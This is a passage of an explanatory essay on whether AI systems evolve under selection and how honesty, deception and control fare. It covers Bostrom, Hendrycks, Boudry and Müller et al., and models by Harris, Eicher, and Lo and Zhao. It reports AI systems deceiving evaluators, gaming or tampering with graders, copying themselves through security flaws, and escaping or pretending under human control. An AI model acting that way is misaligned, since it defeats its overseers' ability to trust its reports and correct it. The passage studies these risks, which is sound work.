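The wide effect of this training resembles a correlated response, this time in a direction the breeder wanted. Researchers had already seen that models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful advice and deceiving people in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that a language model has learned from its training text to imitate many sorts of character, and that training on one behaviour strengthens the sort of character that would behave that way. Natural selection did not start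 with a comparable set of ready-made characters. If this explanation is right, developers could reward a few kinds of honest behaviour and get honesty in many others.

Anthropic has had AI agents search for better training methods. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, and reduced them without making the model less capable. The best method against deception also worked in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on a model 4.5 times as large. It did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

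These results are the best available evidence that developers will succeed where evolution did not. But reward-seeking could produce some of the same improvements. A model that seeks reward will behave honestly in any test where it expects honesty to score well, as the late version of o3 did when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. Success on unfamiliar tasks shows that a model has learned more than a narrow habit, but what it learned may be how to recognise what graders reward.

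Højmark's method could help to show whether a model's honesty depends on its grade. Researchers could take a model that has learned to be truthful and make one copy believe that its grader now rewards convincing falsehoods while its users want the truth, and another copy believe the reverse. If the first copy kept telling the truth, its honesty would not depend on the grade.

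## Could AI systems themselves evolve by natural selection?

Selection can continue after a model's training ends. Companies keep some models and retire others, customers choose among them, and developers build new models with the help of old ones. If new models inherit the traits that made the old ones succeed, AI systems are literally evolving by natural selection. Writers disagree about whether this would be more like the evolution of wild animals or dog breeding.

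### Evolution that discards what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that life's development on Earth from single cells to conscious animals to civilization is weak evidence that evolution tends to produce valuable things. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and would look back on a similar history of success.

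Bostrom then imagines a future in which people can scan their brains and run the resulting minds, called uploads, on computers. Some uploads save effort by handing over their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually decisions about their own lives to specialized software. These more efficient uploads displace the ones that keep doing such tasks themselves. The result could be a rich and complicated society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because love, humour and play no longer help anyone reproduce.

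Uploads could also copy themselves very quickly. Living standards have risen for two centuries because the economy grew faster than the population. Human populations grow slowly because people take years to mature and often don't want many children. If the economy doubled every year but the number of uploads doubled every month, average income would fall to about a two-thousandth of its starting level within a year.

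Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as signals of ability, comparable to the peacock's tail as a signal of health. Advanced agents could instead have auditors inspect their abilities directly, just as professional lenders already trust a borrower's bank statements more than an expensive watch.

A society could try to prevent this with incentives, such as taxes on the hired software and subsidies for conscious minds. But a country that did this alone would become less productive than its neighbours, and selection among countries would undo the policy. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. He acknowledges that a singleton might also become a permanent tyranny.

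He doesn't predict that any of this will happen. The scenarios depend on consciousness and play being inefficient, and nobody knows whether they are. His argument about rival countries is much less speculative, and it applies just as well to a company that gives up speed or profit to make its AI safer.

### Bred like dogs

Hendrycks made a similar argument about competition in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Companies and armies that hand more of their work to AI agents may outcompete those that don't, and agents that need less supervision are more useful to them. If agents that protect their own survival and influence spread more widely, selfish behaviour will spread too, even though nobody wanted it.

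Boudry and Friederich reply that people direct the evolution of AI, as they do that of domestic animals. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents steer it more, and that breeders can select for docility as easily as for anything else. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives a popular version of the argument. Breeders ruthlessly select against dogs that attack people, and an animal counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

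Competition alone doesn't refute this reply. Dog breeders can compete fiercely and still sell gentle dogs, because most customers want gentle dogs. But this requires customers who notice the harmful trait and care about it. The egg companies completely controlled their hens' reproduction and still bred aggressive hens by accident. The researchers who ran the simulated market had the same control over their agents, and the market still ruined the agents' arithmetic. Some buyers also want dangerous animals. Breeders selected certain dogs for aggression towards other animals, and an army might want something similar from an AI.

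Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. They disagree with him mainly about how likely this is.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without anyone controlling it.

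AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms. According to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Szathmáry and his colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they expect any imperfect control to select for systems that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

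In *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal responding to the paper, Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the paper's account of how close it is "overstated". Boudry's longer critique, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that the paper's examples from current AI development belong to the breeder scenario. Developers do use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, but they choose the benchmarks and decide what to copy at every stage.

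Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems can test only "phenotypic", or outward, behaviour. Such tests easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses. A company that tests it 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a billion uses after release would produce about a thousand catastrophes. Dog breeders face the same limitation, but one dog can do far less damage.

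The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

Copying is only part of what such a scenario requires. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking any AI system for five properties:

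- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist in the copies.
- Something makes the copies vary, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some variants do better than others, whether by earning rewards, winning customers or avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The self-copying experiments are good evidence that some systems can have the first and last properties, and an exact copy also has the second. The experiments don't show that variants have competed and accumulated changes outside human control. Rana and Singh also mention an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works, so variation doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. They want developers to record each system's ancestry so that regulators can ask whether it could "become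 a lineage".

A comment on Boudry's blog cites computer viruses and worms as some reassurance. They have spread between computers since the 1980s, sometimes changing their own code, and have not caused civilization to collapse. A large AI model also needs far more computing power than a worm, which makes it harder to hide. However, an ordinary worm can't study a new defence and invent a way past it, while some AI models can already find and exploit security flaws. The history of worms is therefore better evidence of how well people cope with simple self-copying programs than of how well they would cope with capable ones.

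Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which they interpret as requiring people to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. The principle is a reason to take easy precautions early, but it can't show how near the danger is. Their reply is subtitled "The threat of evolvable AI is too grave to be left to intuition", yet they treat the "intuition" they share with Hendrycks as grounds for alarm. Mathematical models can't show how near the danger is either, but anyone who builds one has to state their assumptions.

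### When AI systems design their successors

Harris models a future in which AI systems design the next generation and humans decide how much computing power each design gets. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its successors get, so humans control fitness, but they don't control which successors a program proposes.

DNA mutations are mostly small, and later mutations can reverse them, but an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a line of redesigned programs would practically never return to an earlier program. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as a tree that keeps branching into new programs.

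In such a tree, a program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If both start with one copy, A has three descendants in the next generation and B has one. A's line then stays at three while B's doubles every generation, overtaking A's in the third generation and making up over 99% of the population by the tenth.

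Harris measures long-term success with the lineage exponent. If $Z_n(s)$ is the number of descendants that one copy of program $n$ has after $s$ generations, the exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run. It is 1 for program A and 2 for program B. In some trees the growth rate never settles down, so Harris uses upper and lower versions of the exponent. A lineage takes over if its exponent is reliably higher than that of everything else. A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already counts its most successful branches.

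Nothing so far guarantees that fitness will rise. If each program designed exactly one successor, half as fit as itself, fitness would fall towards zero. Selection couldn't prevent this because there would be no competing designs to select from. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule out such a decline, because it leaves out changes between parent and offspring, which are the only changes in this example.

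One remedy is to have each program sometimes propose an exact copy of itself, but this helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a program with a fitness of 4 copies itself 20% of the time and otherwise designs something useless. Its copies do the same, so in every later generation 80% of the programs are useless and the average fitness is only 0.8. Harris proves a general version. If every program has at least a chance $\eta$ of producing a successor as fit as itself, the long-run average growth factor is at least $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the upper limit of the fitness that the tree can reach. This bound applies only to the long-run average, so the population's fitness may keep fluctuating and can fall below the bound in some generations.

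A stronger condition requires the copies to be "locked", so that they can only produce copies of themselves. In the same example, 20% of the first generation are locked copies with a fitness of 4. The useless programs leave no successors, so the next generation consists entirely of locked copies. If every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy and fitness has an upper limit, almost the whole population eventually has a fitness close to that limit. Without a limit, a new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though many of those successors are useless.

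Programs with high fitness can still be disastrous for people, partly because fitness measures only what humans chose to fund. Even if the fittest programs are good, a few bad ones may do more harm than the rest do good. If 999,999 programs each do one unit of good and one program does ten million units of harm, the net result is about nine million units of harm. Harris proves that expected benefits converge to those of the fittest programs if the average benefit at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. The proof doesn't apply if there is no limit to the harm a rare program can do.

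Deception spreads in this model if it helps a program win resources. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from capability, at most 5, and from deceiving its evaluators, at most 2. The fittest program does both and has a fitness of 7. An equally capable honest program has a fitness of 5, so the deceptive one multiplies 1.4 times as fast. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, honest programs make up about 0.1% of their combined population after 20 generations. This can happen even if nobody wants deception, as long as evaluators can't tell it from real ability.

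Harris suggests using automatic tests instead of human judgement to allocate resources, which would remove the advantage of deceiving people. Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests. Ofria's self-copying programs and the software-repair system that deleted the answer files both got past automatic checks.

The main assumption in Harris's model is that humans keep control of computing power, which makes it a model of breeding. It leaves out communication and alliances among AI systems, their responses to human behaviour, and the merging of code from different lineages. The deception result also assumes that honest and deceptive programs are equally good at designing capable successors. If deception took effort away from useful work, selection might favour less of it.

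### Choosing models by their test scores

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a world in which the models that do best on alignment tests get copied most. The simulation uses no real AI systems. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how much it improves the test score and one for its real value to the world. A deceptive belief improves the score but does harm.

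In the simplest version, if the two numbers have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% for a test unrelated to real value, about 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. Selection on an unrelated test raised the share from 25% to about 35%. The test's quality mattered much more than how strictly the simulation selected for high scores. When no new beliefs could enter the population, stricter selection mostly made the population settle sooner.

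When mutation could introduce new beliefs, scores averaged 0.96 under strict selection and 0.70 under lenient selection, but real value was slightly lower under strict selection.

In a later version, beliefs came in benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. A population that drew 10% of its beliefs from the deceptive cluster ended up with 32% deceptive beliefs, a result Eicher calls troubling. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, though. The neutral cluster also contains some deceptive beliefs, meaning ones that score well and do harm, so the population must have started with more than 10%.

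Eicher then tried several remedies. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's real value when done alone. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognizing value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Eicher got the best results by combining changing questions with improving evaluators and mutation. This raised real value by 0.12 and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 9 percentage points, with no significant change in scores. Better questions plausibly work only if evaluators can interpret the answers, but Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so the simulation doesn't show which were necessary.

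The simulation's central assumption is that each belief contributes separately to a model's score and value. Real models combine their beliefs, and some may detect that they are being tested. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that one sufficiently harmful belief ruins everything.

### Repairs and rewards

Neither of these models includes AI's effect on the human population. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let the two populations affect each other. Each AI instance (a fixed amount of computing power running a model) either spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on serving humans or spends all of them on replicating itself. They call the helpful behaviour aligned, whatever the system's goals are.

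Benefiting humans doesn't by itself give an AI lineage a selective advantage. A larger or richer human population can support more AI, but this benefits every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. The helpful lineages therefore become a smaller share of the total, as the cooperators did against the defectors earlier, unless humans single them out for support.

Lo and Zhao consider two ways humans might favour helpful instances: giving them extra resources in normal times, or restoring them first after a disaster. Copies of a model share weights and data centres, so one failure can disable all of them at once. If humans restore helpful instances first, helping humans works like insurance, with a small regular disadvantage and a large benefit when disaster strikes.

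Suppose disasters happen in 2% of AI generations, helping uses up 10% of an instance's resources, humans restore only helpful instances, and the lineage can't repair itself. If no instances help, the lineage dies in the first disaster. If all of them help, it survives but grows slowly. If 20% help, it does better than in either of those cases, and after 100 generations it would typically be about 170 times as large as if all of them helped.

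If $p$ is the chance of a disaster, $s$ the probability that humans correctly restore a helpful instance and withhold help from a selfish one, and $h$ the lineage's own ability to repair itself as a fraction of what humans can do for it, selection favours a helpful share of

$$\frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)h}{2s-1}$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The table uses the same disaster rate and cost as before.

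| Human accuracy ($s$) | No self-repair ($h = 0$) | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Help disappears even when AI systems are still far worse at repairing themselves than humans are. It also disappears if humans make too many mistakes, because they then restore selfish instances that haven't helped.

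Regular rewards are much more effective. At 95% accuracy, a reward worth 12% of an instance's normal earnings is enough for selection to favour help from every instance, even if the lineage can repair itself completely. AI then doesn't have to depend on humans for survival, but humans have to keep giving these rewards and checking which instances deserve them.

People may not check, because checking takes effort and those who don't check may enjoy the same benefits. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are shared equally, selection among humans eliminates those who check. This is the least realistic part of the paper, because it treats checking as an inherited trait. Societies usually pay for inspectors through taxes, and a law can change far faster than a population evolves.

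Punishing selfish systems is harder to get right. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping uses up 10% of an instance's resources, pretending to help 15%, and escaping human control 20%. Human evaluators misjudge 10% of the instances that neither pretend nor escape. Selection then favours real help only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. A smaller penalty favours selfishness, and a larger one favours pretending, because honest helpers sometimes receive the penalty by mistake while successful pretenders never do.

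In this model, imperfect control doesn't always select for escape, so the warning that it will is too strong. Imperfect control works over a wide range of penalties here because pretending and escaping each use well over the 10% of an instance's resources that helping uses. If either used less than about 11%, no penalty would work. That may be more realistic for capable agents. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

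The benefits of human control may also fade quickly once it ends. If humans stop distinguishing between helpful and selfish systems, a lineage that uses 5% of its resources to help will fall to about 8% of its original size relative to a selfish rival within 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao think many AI generations could fit into one human generation.

The insurance argument assumes that instances of the same lineage choose independently. If every copy did the same thing at the same time, a mixture would offer no protection, and selection would favour whichever single behaviour did better. This assumption matters because copies of one model often do behave alike. The model behind the argument also leaves out AI systems that plan around human responses, and most of the companies, governments and other institutions through which people make decisions about AI.

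### Would AI spare a host it needs?

More generally, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, since a parasite that killed them all would die too. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, the human population never dies out if AI systems can't recover from disasters without human help. As humans become scarcer, they can repair less, so each disaster destroys more of the AI population, which then does less harm to people. In one simulation, the human population falls, the AI population collapses, humans recover, and then the AI population starts growing again.

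This protection would not keep people safe, because they could still suffer one collapse after another. It also requires AI to run into trouble before humans die out, which dependence doesn't guarantee. A driving Y chromosome, for example, depends completely on females and eliminates them anyway. Biologists may also underestimate how often parasites destroy their hosts, because a parasite that did so would usually have disappeared too.

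Parasites that can live on several species are more dangerous to each of them. A fungus that infects frogs and other amphibians has driven some species extinct while surviving on others. An AI population that could get its electricity, hardware and repairs from machines would similarly depend less on human survival. It would then be more like a competitor than a parasite. Humans have wiped out many species they didn't depend on by taking over their land.

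Lo and Zhao also simulated AI systems that could partly repair themselves and grow without human help. About a third of AI instances had to be helpful for the human population to keep growing as AI spread. The share started lower, but a growing human population could raise it by offering more repairs. Humans reached safety within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions. The outcome depended on when disasters struck, because several early ones could slow the growth of AI long enough for the human population to grow.
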